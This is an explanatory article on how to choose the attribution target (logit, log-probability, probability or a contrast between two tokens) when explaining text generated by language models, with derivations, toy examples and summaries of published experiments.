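# Choosing what to attribute when explaining text generated by a language model

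## Why generated text has no single output to explain

Input attribution explains what a machine-learning model did with a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to some number the model computed. Researchers developed most of the common methods on classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories, such as positive or negative film reviews. Large language models instead write text one piece at a time and compute thousands of numbers for each piece, so anyone who wants to explain the text must first choose which number to explain. This number is called the attribution target. Changing the target can change which words of the prompt look important, even when the model, the prompt and the attribution method stay the same.

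### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The examples below treat every word as one token, though real tokenizers often split them.) At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

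$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model is about to write a French adjective and only three candidates matter: *noir* with a logit of 3, *blanc* with 1 and *grand* with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these probabilities exactly as they are, because the extra factor cancels. A change in a single logit is therefore not by itself a change in the model's behaviour, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), a paper on attribution in language models, points out.

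A decoding rule now picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token joins the input and the model runs again. The tokens written so far are the generated prefix, and each of them has been an output once and is an input at every later step. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the step probabilities:

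$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with $y_{<t}$ standing for the prefix before token $t$. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum of log-probabilities, measured in nats. If a model writes *Le chien est noir* with step probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.84, the sentence has a probability of about 0.57 and a log-probability of about −0.55 nats.

### Scoring a response without writing a new one

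A model ordinarily samples a response from the product formula, but an analyst can also use the formula to compute the probability of a response fixed in advance, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) does to compare models. This method, called forced scoring, takes a single run of the model, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) sets out the steps. The analyst joins the prompt to the response and drops the response's last token, since nothing after it needs predicting. The model returns a row of logits for every position. The analyst keeps the last rows, one per response token, and converts them to log-probabilities. Each row has an entry for the response token it predicts, and the sum of these entries is the response's log-probability. For the French sentence, the model receives the prompt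 followed by *Le chien est*, and the last four rows score *Le*, *chien*, *est* and *noir*.

Attribution needs forced scoring because many attribution methods change the prompt and measure how a score changes. If the model generated a new response after each change, it might produce *Le chien est grand*, which doesn't contain *noir*, the word to be explained. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of forced scoring. It scores one stored response twice, first after the original prompt and then after a copy in which an end-of-text token replaces each prompt token under study. It then divides the difference between the two summed log-probabilities among the replaced tokens. The response tokens are identical in both runs, but the model's internal representations of them change because the prompts differ.

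Forced scoring requires access to the model's probabilities. For services that return only text, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes having the model write again and measuring how similar the new text is to the old. An analyst can also force any text, including text the model would hardly ever write, and *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software library for attribution, warns users about forced text that is very different from the model's natural output.

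### Three ways of dividing a number

Let $f(x)$ be the number to explain and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Three methods are common in the literature, and each divides $f$ differently.

Gradient times input takes the gradient of $f$ at a token's embedding, which measures how sensitive the number is to small changes there, and multiplies it by the embedding itself:

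$$A_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i.$$

It needs only one forward and one backward pass. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models, uses it on multiple-choice questions and takes $f$ to be the summed log-probability of an answer option. Each option therefore has its own set of scores over the same question.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

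$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

For text, the baseline is often a row of all-zero embeddings. The method is attractive because it satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference in the target between the real input and the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

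Erasure removes or masks one token at a time and records the change in the number:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{\neg i}),$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to classifiers of film reviews, measuring how far the log-likelihood of the correct label shifted, relative to its original value, when a word disappeared. Some words had negative importance: the classifier did better without them. Erasure needs an extra run of the model for every token it tests.

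The methods can disagree even on simple functions. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0, while integrated gradients and erasure, both with a baseline of 0, give it 1. The methods also disagree on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3). Integrated gradients from zero assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Erasure assigns 1 to each, because setting either input to zero makes the result zero, so its scores total 2 even though the function rises by only 1 from the baseline.

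These attribution methods all require a single number to explain. Each formula takes the gradient of one quantity or subtracts one quantity from another, so none can be applied directly to a sentence. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines attribution methods for a function with many inputs and one real-valued output.

### One natural number, or two hundred thousand

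With a classifier, the output to explain is obvious. If the model labels a review "positive", the analyst attributes the score for "positive" to the input tokens. Analysts may still disagree about whether that score should be the logit or the probability.

A language model that writes four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 computes 200,000 logits. Any of these could be the output to explain, as could a sum, average or difference of them. Sundararajan and colleagues had to depart from the pattern used for classifiers in their machine translation experiments. Their system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", and they attributed the probability of each German piece separately. The attribution for *und* fell mostly on "and", and the attribution for *morgen* fell mostly on "morning". Sarti and colleagues describe the general result as a matrix with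 a row for every input and a column for every generated token. Each new column covers more inputs than the last because the tokens already generated become inputs too.

Explaining a single generated word still differs somewhat from explaining a classifier's output. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) observe that choosing the next word from tens of thousands of candidates settles part of speech, number, tense and meaning all at once, and that the usual methods combine the evidence for all of these into one map. Miglani and colleagues note that there are "numerous choices for the appropriate target".

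### Three questions about *noir*

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates the difficulty with a prompt that asks for a French translation of "The dog is black". The model writes *Le chien est noir*. Why *noir*? The question has at least three readings:

- Which of all the tokens in front of the model, prompt and generated prefix alike, helped it predict *noir*?
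- Given that the model had already written *Le chien est*, which prompt tokens account for *noir*?
- Which prompt tokens account for the whole sentence that ends in *noir*?

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers differ. It uses the earlier step probabilities and erasure with forced scoring, with changes measured in log-probability. Erasing "black" from the prompt cuts the probability of *noir* from 0.84 to 0.06 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other words. Erasing "dog" cuts *Le* from 0.90 to 0.60 and *chien* from 0.80 to 0.04, but doesn't change *noir*, because *chien* is still in the prefix. Erasing the generated word *est* cuts *noir* to 0.03.

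| Erased token | Change for *noir* (nats) | Change for the whole sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "black" (prompt) | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| "dog" (prompt) | 0 | 3.40 |
| *est* (generated prefix) | 3.33 | not eligible |

The token *est* scores highest as an explanation of *noir* if every token can receive attribution, but "black" scores highest if only prompt tokens can. When the whole translated sentence is being explained, "dog" scores higher than "black", even though "dog" had no effect on *noir*. All of these scores are correct, but an analyst who reported one of them as "the" explanation of the translation would mislead the reader.

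Nguyen shows the same shift with integrated gradients. Attribution for *noir* concentrates on *Le chien est* when those words are eligible, and on "black" when they are not. With the single-token erasure used in the table, ruling out the generated prefix only deletes a row, and "black" keeps its 2.64. With integrated gradients, ruling out the prefix can also change how the prompt tokens rank against each other. An eligible prefix is interpolated from the baseline along with the prompt, whereas an ineligible one keeps its real embeddings throughout, so the gradients at the prompt tokens differ.

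### Five decisions before any calculation

Nguyen's remedy is to write the question down before computing anything. An "attribution contract", as he names it, has five parts, and each is a decision for the analyst:

1. Which score to divide. For *noir* this might be its logit, its probability or its log-probability, which rank the prompt tokens differently in Nguyen's experiments. The score is the attribution target.
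2. What to hold fixed. A token held fixed stays in the model's input at its real value, but the method neither perturbs it nor gives it attribution. An internal decision can be held fixed too: some models route each token through a few of many sub-networks, and the analyst may freeze the routes chosen for the real input or let them vary along the path.
3. Which output to explain. It may be *noir* alone, a phrase such as *est noir*, or the full sentence. This is the explained span.
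4. Which generation process produced it. Most language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over many rounds, so they have no next token, and an analyst may want to explain an intermediate state or find the round that settled on a word.
5. Which features are eligible to receive attribution. They may be the prompt tokens only, or the generated prefix as well, which in Nguyen's measurements drew about as much attribution as the user's question.

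The parts of a contract constrain one another. For *noir*, switching from "all tokens" to "prompt tokens only" changes both what is fixed and what is eligible, while the score and the output stay the same. Explaining the whole sentence instead changes both the score and the output. Nguyen does not recommend one contract over the others and says the choice depends on what the explanation is for.

Someone debugging an invented fact in a summary may find most of the attribution on the summary's own preceding words and conclude that the source document played no part. It would be more useful to ask which passage of the source accounts for the invention, given those words. An auditor looking for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer can make the same mistake, and adjust how the model continues its own text without examining the passage that triggered the answer.

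## Choosing between logit, log-probability and probability for one token

Once an analyst has picked *noir* as the word to explain, they can attribute its logit, its probability or its log-probability. In the running example, these are 3, 0.84 and −0.17 nats. They are different functions of the prompt, and how much the difference matters depends on the attribution method. Probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, and gradient times input puts the prompt tokens in the same order for both, as does erasure. With integrated gradients, switching between the two can reverse the order. The logit can give a different order from the other two scores under any of these methods.

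### How the three gradients are related

Write $z_t$ for the logit of the explained token and $p_t$ for its probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

The gradient of the last term is $\sum_v e^{z_v} \nabla z_v$ divided by $\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Each $e^{z_v}$ over that sum is just $p_v$, so

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v.$$

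The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of the target's own logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by probability. The gradient of the probability follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \log p_t.$$

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same formulas for image classifiers, which also end in a softmax.

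The subtraction can easily change which prompt token ranks first. Take the three French candidates again, with *noir* at 0.84, *blanc* at 0.11 and *grand* at 0.04. Suppose that strengthening one prompt token raises the logits of both colour words at a rate of 2 and leaves *grand* unchanged, while strengthening a second token raises *noir* at a rate of 1 and lowers *blanc* at the same rate. The first token's gradient for the logit of *noir* is twice the second's. But its probability-weighted average over all three logits is 1.92, so its gradient for the log-probability is only 0.08. The second token's average is 0.73, so its gradient is 0.27. This reversal is reasonable because the model was already almost certain to write a colour, and only the second token affects which one.

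Moving the target's own share out of the average gives a form that will be useful below:

$$\nabla \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{v \neq t} \frac{p_v}{1 - p_t} \nabla z_v\Big).$$

The term in brackets compares the target with the other candidate tokens, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability. It is also the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$. The factor in front depends only on the model's confidence in the target, so it is the same for every prompt token.

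### When probability and log-probability can disagree

At the real input, $p_t$ is a fixed positive number. Gradient times input for the probability therefore equals gradient times input for the log-probability multiplied by $p_t$, which is 0.84 for *noir*. The scores shrink but their ranking stays the same, whether the analyst sorts by signed or absolute values. Comparing the two rankings is an easy way to check the software, since any difference means there is a bug or a rounding problem.

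Erasure needs a different argument because it compares two inputs. The score of token $i$ is either $p_t(x) - p_t(x_{\neg i})$ or $\log p_t(x) - \log p_t(x_{\neg i})$. The first term is the same for every token, and both differences get smaller as the probability after erasure gets larger. Both scores therefore rank the tokens in the same order, from the lowest probability after erasure to the highest.

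That holds only for signed scores. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5, and erasing one token raises it to 0.9 while erasing another lowers it to 0.2. The probability rises by 0.4 or falls by 0.3, and the log-probability rises by 0.59 nats or falls by 0.92. An analyst who ranks the tokens by the size of the change, ignoring its direction, gets opposite orders from the two scores.

With integrated gradients, $p_t$ changes along the path. The two attributions are

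$$A_i^{\log p} = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} \log p_t \, d\alpha, \qquad A_i^{p} = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 p_t \, \nabla_{x_i} \log p_t \, d\alpha,$$

with every quantity inside the integrals evaluated at the point $\alpha$ of the path. The extra $p_t$ can't come out of the second integral. It gives little weight to the stretch where the target is still improbable and more to the stretch where the target has become likely. If different prompt tokens do their work on different stretches, their order can change.

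### A three-word vocabulary

A toy model with a vocabulary of A, B and C shows the effect. The explained token is A. At the baseline the logits are 0, 4 and 2, so B is the most likely token and A has a probability of 0.016. The prompt has two tokens, each represented by a number that is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the real input. Token 1 lowers B's logit by 12 times its number, and token 2 lowers C's logit by 4 times its number. At the real input the logits are 0, −8 and −2, and A has a probability of 0.88.

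Along the straight path, the logits of A, B and C are $0$, $4 - 12\alpha$ and $2 - 4\alpha$. Neither token affects A's logit, so every method gives both tokens a logit attribution of zero, even though A goes from very unlikely to nearly certain. For the log-probability, the formulas above reduce to $12\int p_B \, d\alpha$ for token 1 and $4\int p_C \, d\alpha$ for token 2. For the probability, each integrand is also multiplied by $p_A$.

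| Method | Log-probability: token 1 | Log-probability: token 2 | Probability: token 1 | Probability: token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.004 | 0.48 | 0.003 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.71 | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Erasure | 3.89 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Gradient times input ranks token 2 first for both scores, and erasure ranks token 1 first for both. Integrated gradients ranks token 1 first for log-probability and token 2 first for probability. Its attributions satisfy completeness for both scores. The log-probability attributions, 2.71 and 1.30, add up to the rise of about 4.02 nats, and the probability attributions, 0.32 and 0.54, add up to the rise of about 0.86.

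The reversal comes from the early part of the path. Over the first quarter, A's probability climbs from 0.016 to 0.155. This is 2.28 nats, more than half of the total gain in log-probability, but only 0.14 in probability, about a sixth of the total. Token 1 has most of its effect there, by lowering the probability of B, the initial favourite. By the halfway point B is down to 0.06, and C is level with A at 0.47. From then on, C is nearly all of the remaining competition, and token 2 suppresses it while A's probability is high enough for this to raise it substantially.

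Both orders are valid. With log-probability, a token's credit depends on the proportional gain, so an increase from 1% to 10% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. Credit depends on the gain in percentage points if the target is probability. Choosing between these targets requires deciding which kind of gain matters.

The table also shows how much the attribution method matters for a given score. At the real input, B's probability is about 0.0003, so a slight change to token 1 barely affects the score, and gradient times input gives the token almost no credit. Removing token 1, however, would raise B's probability and cut A's to 0.018.

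### The case against the raw logit

The zeros in the toy model arise because a token's logit does not reflect changes in the logits of competing tokens. A worse weakness of the logit is that it can produce nonzero attributions even when no token's probability changes.

The probabilities ignore a constant added to every logit, as the French example showed, and the amount doesn't even have to be a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to all the logits:

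$$\tilde z_v(x) = z_v(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

The new model assigns the same probabilities as the old one for every input, but the gradient of each logit has changed by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything. The gradient of the log-probability does not change, because it is the gradient of the target's logit minus a weighted average of all the logits' gradients. The weights sum to 1, so both terms gain $\nabla g(x)$ and it cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

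In the toy model, adding a token 3 that raises all three logits by 5 changes none of the output probabilities. Attribution for A's logit now gives 5 to token 3 and nothing to the two tokens that made A likely. Attribution for A's log-probability still gives 2.71 and 1.30 to those two tokens and 0 to token 3.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They added to every logit ten times the summed activity at the top-left corner of the last pooling layer. The model classified exactly as before. They then ran Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at an internal layer to draw a heatmap over the image. The altered model's heatmaps highlighted the top-left corner when the target was a logit, whether the object was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, but were the same as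 the original model's when the target was a probability. Further training would not undo the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so no error signal passes back through the added connection.

That model was deliberately sabotaged, so the result doesn't show how large the common component is in an unaltered model. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, offer some older evidence that it is not negligible. They trained an image network on handwritten digits, gave it a picture of a 3 and drew gradient-times-input maps for several of its logits. The 3 was clearly visible in all of them, including the maps for 7 and 5, and many pixels that people would call irrelevant had positive scores in every map. To address this, they kept a pixel's positive score for the chosen label only if no other label gave that pixel a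 higher score, and a negative score only if no other label gave it a lower one. This is practical for ten digits, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would take a gradient calculation for each token.

If nothing in the classification task fixes the gradients of individual logits, it is odd that logit maps usually look sensible. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that the logits of an ordinary network also act as a rough model of what inputs of each class look like. In their experiments on small colour images, training that strengthened this implicit model made the gradients more structured and explanatory, and training that weakened it had the opposite effect. If they are right, a logit map partly shows how typical an input is of its class, which is different from why the network preferred that class to the others.

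All of these experiments used image classifiers. The algebra applies equally to language models because it uses only the softmax, but the size of the effect would need to be measured for each model. An analyst can roughly gauge it by attributing the logit of an unrelated token at the same position. If the map for *noir* looks much like the map for *parapluie*, most of it has little to do with *noir*.

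### The case for it

Scores taken after the softmax shrink when the model's prediction is confident. The rewritten formula for $\nabla \log p_t$ includes the factor $1 - p_t$, which reduces each score to a hundredth of the corresponding log-odds score at a probability of 0.99, and to a ten-thousandth at 0.9999. The gradient of the probability includes the factor $p_t(1 - p_t)$, so it also approaches zero when the probability is close to 0. This flattening is called saturation. The gradient of the logit has no such factor.

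*GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit for this reason. Its system classifies cases from several kinds of data, such as heart scans and tables of patient information, when some of the data are missing and another model has filled them in. It scores each piece of evidence by gradient and reduces the influence of those that score low. Shi, Yu and colleagues argue that using the log-probability could make informative pieces look unimportant merely because the classifier was sure of its answer.

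This argument is weaker for ranking tokens within a single prediction. The factor $1 - p_t$ is the same for every prompt token, so at a single input point it shrinks all the scores together and cannot reorder them. The logit and log-probability rankings differ because the logit omits the rival tokens, not because of saturation. Shrinkage matters when comparing the sizes of scores across predictions. GAUGE relies on such comparisons because it applies one threshold to every case. An analyst who averages attributions over many generated words needs them too, since the words to which the model gave the highest probability would contribute almost nothing to the average. Very small gradients are also more affected by rounding on low-precision hardware.

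Erasure saturates as well. Suppose a prompt token adds 5 to the target's logit and leaves the other logits alone. If the target would otherwise have a probability of 0.01, the token raises it to 0.60, a gain of 4.1 nats in log-probability. If the target would otherwise have a probability of 0.99, the same increase in logit adds only 0.01 nats. That small figure correctly reflects how little the output changed, but it is a misleading measure of how strongly the token pushed the model toward the target.

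For that second purpose, the log-odds are better than the raw logit. They compare the target with the other tokens, are unaffected by a shift common to all logits, and have no shrinking factor. In the toy model, integrated gradients on the log-odds of A gives 3.19 to token 1 and 2.94 to token 2, which are much closer together than under either probability score.

### Subtracting the mean logit

A simpler repair for the shift problem is to subtract the plain average of all the logits from the target's logit:

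$$\bar z_t = z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v z_v,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Any $g(x)$ added to every logit is also added to their average and cancels. The centred logit doesn't saturate, and it remains a linear function of the logits, so attributions to it are easy to add and subtract. In the toy model it gives 4.00 to token 1, 1.33 to token 2 and 0 to the token that raises every logit, under all three attribution methods.

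Those figures are good in large part because the vocabulary has only three tokens. The gradient of the centred logit subtracts an unweighted average over all tokens, whereas the gradient of the log-probability weights each token by its probability. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt token that lowers the logit of the one serious rival by 12 changes the unweighted average by only 0.00024, so centring gives it almost no credit. Subtracting the mean therefore fixes the shift problem but, for a real language model, still misses most of a prompt token's effect on rivals.

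The limitation matters for research on models' internal workings, where the logit is a common endpoint. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for graphing the steps by which a model arrives at a particular next token. The graph runs from the prompt tokens, through internal features that people can often interpret, to the logits of candidate output tokens. The researchers freeze the model's attention patterns and some of its other nonlinear parts so that every edge represents a linear effect. A logit fits this design well, but log-probability is a nonlinear function of all the logits, so linear edges would not in general add up to it.

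One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a small model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from the name and has positive edges to the basketball logit and negative edges to the football logit. Both paths support basketball, but only the one from the name helps to explain why the model didn't write "football". Centring would not separate the two paths. If the "sport" path raised the logits of ten sports by 3 each in a vocabulary of 50,000, the mean would rise by 0.0006, so the path would keep almost all of its credit. Contrastive targets would separate them by subtracting the football logit instead of the mean.

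### What happens when researchers switch the score

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made what was, as far as they knew, the first comparison between probabilities and logits in text attribution. They planted artificial words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that those words alone determined the correct label. They then trained classifiers on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts and confirmed that the classifiers had learnt to use the planted words. The researchers therefore knew which words a good attribution should rank highest, which attribution research usually can't establish. They measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted.

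Switching between logit and probability made a large difference for integrated gradients, but not for plain gradients or gradient times input. On an LSTM with a baseline of zeros and a single planted word in each long film review, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with the logit and 0.78 with the probability. On a BERT classifier, precision in one setting for toxic comments fell from 0.69 with the logit to about 0.28 with the probability. The logit usually did better, but in one LSTM setting precision rose from 0.71 with the logit to 0.77 with the probability, and the choice made no difference for BERT with a baseline of zeros.

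This pattern follows from the formulas for the models Bastings and colleagues studied, which were two-way classifiers that compute a probability from a single logit through a sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$, so methods that use one input point must rank words the same way for $p$ and $z$, and only a method that moves along a path can rank them differently. With a sigmoid, the logit is already the log-odds, and there are no rival logits that could all shift together, so the good results for "logits" in these experiments don't support using the raw logit of one word among 50,000.

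Lerma and Lucas saw something similar when they tried log-probabilities on an image classifier. In their published example, switching from probability to log-probability barely changed the heatmap from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one input, but visibly changed the heatmap from RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that accumulates gradients along a path. They describe these tests as preliminary.

The most direct evidence for generated text comes from Nguyen (2026), who compared all three scores on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that routes tokens between sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each, always choosing the most probable next token. Nguyen computed integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline for the logit, log-probability and probability of the generated tokens, changing nothing else, and compared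 the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. He reports the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, and the share of the top five tokens that two rankings have in common.

| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

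When the same method is used to explain the same word, attributions for log-probability and probability share on average about two of their five most important prompt tokens. This pair has the lowest agreement, even though the two gradients point in the same direction at every point of the path. The disagreement must come from how integrated gradients weights and sums those points. If Nguyen had used gradient times input, the correlation between the two sets of attributions would have been 1, apart from rounding error.

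It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the scores themselves, because the computed integrated gradients are far from their exact values on this model. Nguyen used 60 of the questions to measure how much of the change in the logit the attributions failed to account for. The median error was 56% of the change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. He traces most of this error to the routing, which jumps between sub-networks as the input moves along the path. He does not report how many steps he used when comparing the scores, or how well two rankings for the same score agree when only the number of steps changes. Without the second figure, we can't rule out that numerical error accounts for some of the gap between 0.47 and 1.

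The toy model shows that the error can differ between scores, even without routing. With five steps and the summation rule Nguyen used, the attributions for log-probability miss 25% of the total change, while those for probability are off by less than 2%. An analyst should therefore check completeness separately for each score before interpreting a difference between them.

His results also come from one model, one attribution method and short factual answers. They show that the choice of score can matter a good deal in practice, but I don't expect the particular correlations to hold for long answers or for a model without routing.

 

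### Which score suits which purpose

Log-probability is a sensible default for explaining why a model gave a word a high probability. It weights every rival word by its probability and doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount. The usual training loss for a single correct answer is the negative log-probability, so, as Lerma and Lucas point out, attributing the log-probability shows how each input affected that loss. The log-probabilities of successive words can be added, so the target is easy to extend to a phrase. Log-probability works badly when the model is almost certain. If every prompt token has an attribution close to zero and the word's probability is 0.999, the likely cause is saturation, and the log-odds or a larger change to the prompt will be more informative.

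Probability is a suitable score when the consequences depend on the change in percentage points. Suppose a company samples thousands of replies a day and wants to know which line of its instructions makes a forbidden word appear. The word's probability at a given step is the rate at which the model will sample it there, so a line that raises it from 0.02 to 0.30 matters far more than one that raises it from 0.00001 to 0.001. Log-probability would reverse that ranking, scoring the first line at 2.7 nats and the second at 4.6. For a safety researcher studying a rare but catastrophic output, the second line's hundredfold increase may matter more, and log-probability is then the better score.

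The raw logit suits a narrower range of work, mainly tracing which internal components push a particular word up. Centring it is worthwhile even there, and takes almost no computation. A difference between two logits needs no centring, because any shift common to both cancels. When the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, a map based on one raw logit needs a log-probability map beside it. A prompt token that scores high for the logit but near zero for the log-probability has probably raised the target's rivals along with the target. A token that scores near zero for the logit but high for the log-probability has lowered the rivals, as both tokens did in the three-word example.

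The choice of score also matters when an analyst tests an attribution by deleting the top-ranked tokens and measuring how far the score falls. Srinivas and Fleuret advise measuring probability or accuracy instead of the logit, because the logit can fall a long way without changing what the model would output.

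## Explaining why the model chose one word over another

A log-probability depends on how the target fares against every other token in the vocabulary at once. Often the analyst has a narrower question, such as why the model wrote *noir* and not *blanc*. A contrastive target answers it. This is the logit of the generated token $t$ minus the logit of one chosen alternative $f$, which researchers call the foil:

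$$c_{t,f}(x) = z_t(x) - z_f(x).$$

### One comparison instead of fifty thousand

Dividing one token's softmax probability by another's cancels the denominator they share, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p_t}{p_f} = z_t - z_f.$$

The contrastive target is therefore the log-odds between the two tokens. If the logits are 3 for *noir* and 1 for *blanc*, the target is 2, and *noir* is about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as likely as *blanc*. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the target, as in the previous section, and its gradient doesn't shrink when one token's probability is close to 1.

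The gradient of the log-probability turns out to be built from these contrasts. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the formula from the previous section can take the form

$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_v p_v \,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_v) = \sum_{v \neq t} p_v \,\nabla c_{t,v}.$$

This is a probability-weighted average of the contrasts with every token in the vocabulary, where the target's contrast with itself counts as zero. In the earlier French example, one prompt token raised the logit of *noir* at a rate of 1 and lowered *blanc* at the same rate. Its contrast is 2 against *blanc* and 1 against *grand*. Weighting these contrasts by the rivals' probabilities, 0.11 and 0.04, and adding them gives roughly the 0.27 found earlier, but a reader can't tell from that total which rival contributed most.

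Erasure mixes the contrasts differently, because erasing a prompt token also changes the rivals' probabilities. If $A_{t,v}$ is the token's erasure score for the contrast with $v$, its score for the log-probability is

$$\log \sum_v p_v \, e^{A_{t,v}},$$

with $p_v$ taken at the real input. The exponential gives a lot of weight to any rival that the erased token was holding down. In the three-word vocabulary of the previous section, B had a probability of only 0.0003, but erasing token 1 would have given it back 12 logits, and $e^{12}$ is about 163,000. B therefore accounts for almost all of token 1's 3.89 nats.

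A contrast with a single foil avoids this mixing but leaves out effects on words outside the pair. For example, a prompt token that lowers only the logit of *grand* makes *noir* more likely, but its score in the contrast between *noir* and *blanc* is zero.

### Barking, crying and walking

Yin and Neubig introduce the idea with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". The table shows invented contributions of three prompt tokens to the logits of "barking" and two foils, followed by the differences between "barking" and each foil.

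| Prompt token | barking | crying | walking | barking − crying | barking − walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "stop" | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

"From" ranks first for the plain logit because it calls for a word ending in "-ing". "Barking", "crying" and "walking" all have that ending, so "from" drops to zero in both contrasts. "Dog" ranks first against "crying" because dogs cry less than they bark, and "stop" ranks first against "walking" because people seldom want to prevent walking. The zeros mean that "from" helped both words equally, not that the model ignored it. If the foil were "bark", "from" would probably rank first.

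If nothing else contributes, the logits are 9, 6.3 and 6.5, and "barking" has a probability of 0.87 among these three words. If we treat the contributions as gradient-times-input scores, the scores for the log-probability are 0.18 for "dog" and 0.15 for "stop". This map correctly leaves out "from", since every candidate in this tiny vocabulary has the "-ing", but it doesn't distinguish the two separate reasons, which get nearly equal scores.

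Yin and Neubig's maps for GPT-2 show the same pattern. Plain gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, whereas the contrastive maps highlight "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

### Tests on grammar

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had already applied contrastive explanations to two text classification benchmarks in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. Yin and Neubig extended the approach to language models with contrastive versions of gradient times input, erasure and the gradient norm, which sums the absolute values of the gradient's components. With gradient times input, erasure or integrated gradients, the analyst can compute a map for each word's logit and subtract one from the other. With the gradient norm, the analyst has to subtract before taking the norm,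 because the norm discards the signs.

Yin and Neubig tested the methods on examples where the relevant word was known in advance. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word "teenagers" determines which sentence is correct, so a good explanation of why a model chose "themselves" over "herself" should rank "teenagers" high. Yin and Neubig describe 12 grammar patterns of this kind, but their detailed results list 11.

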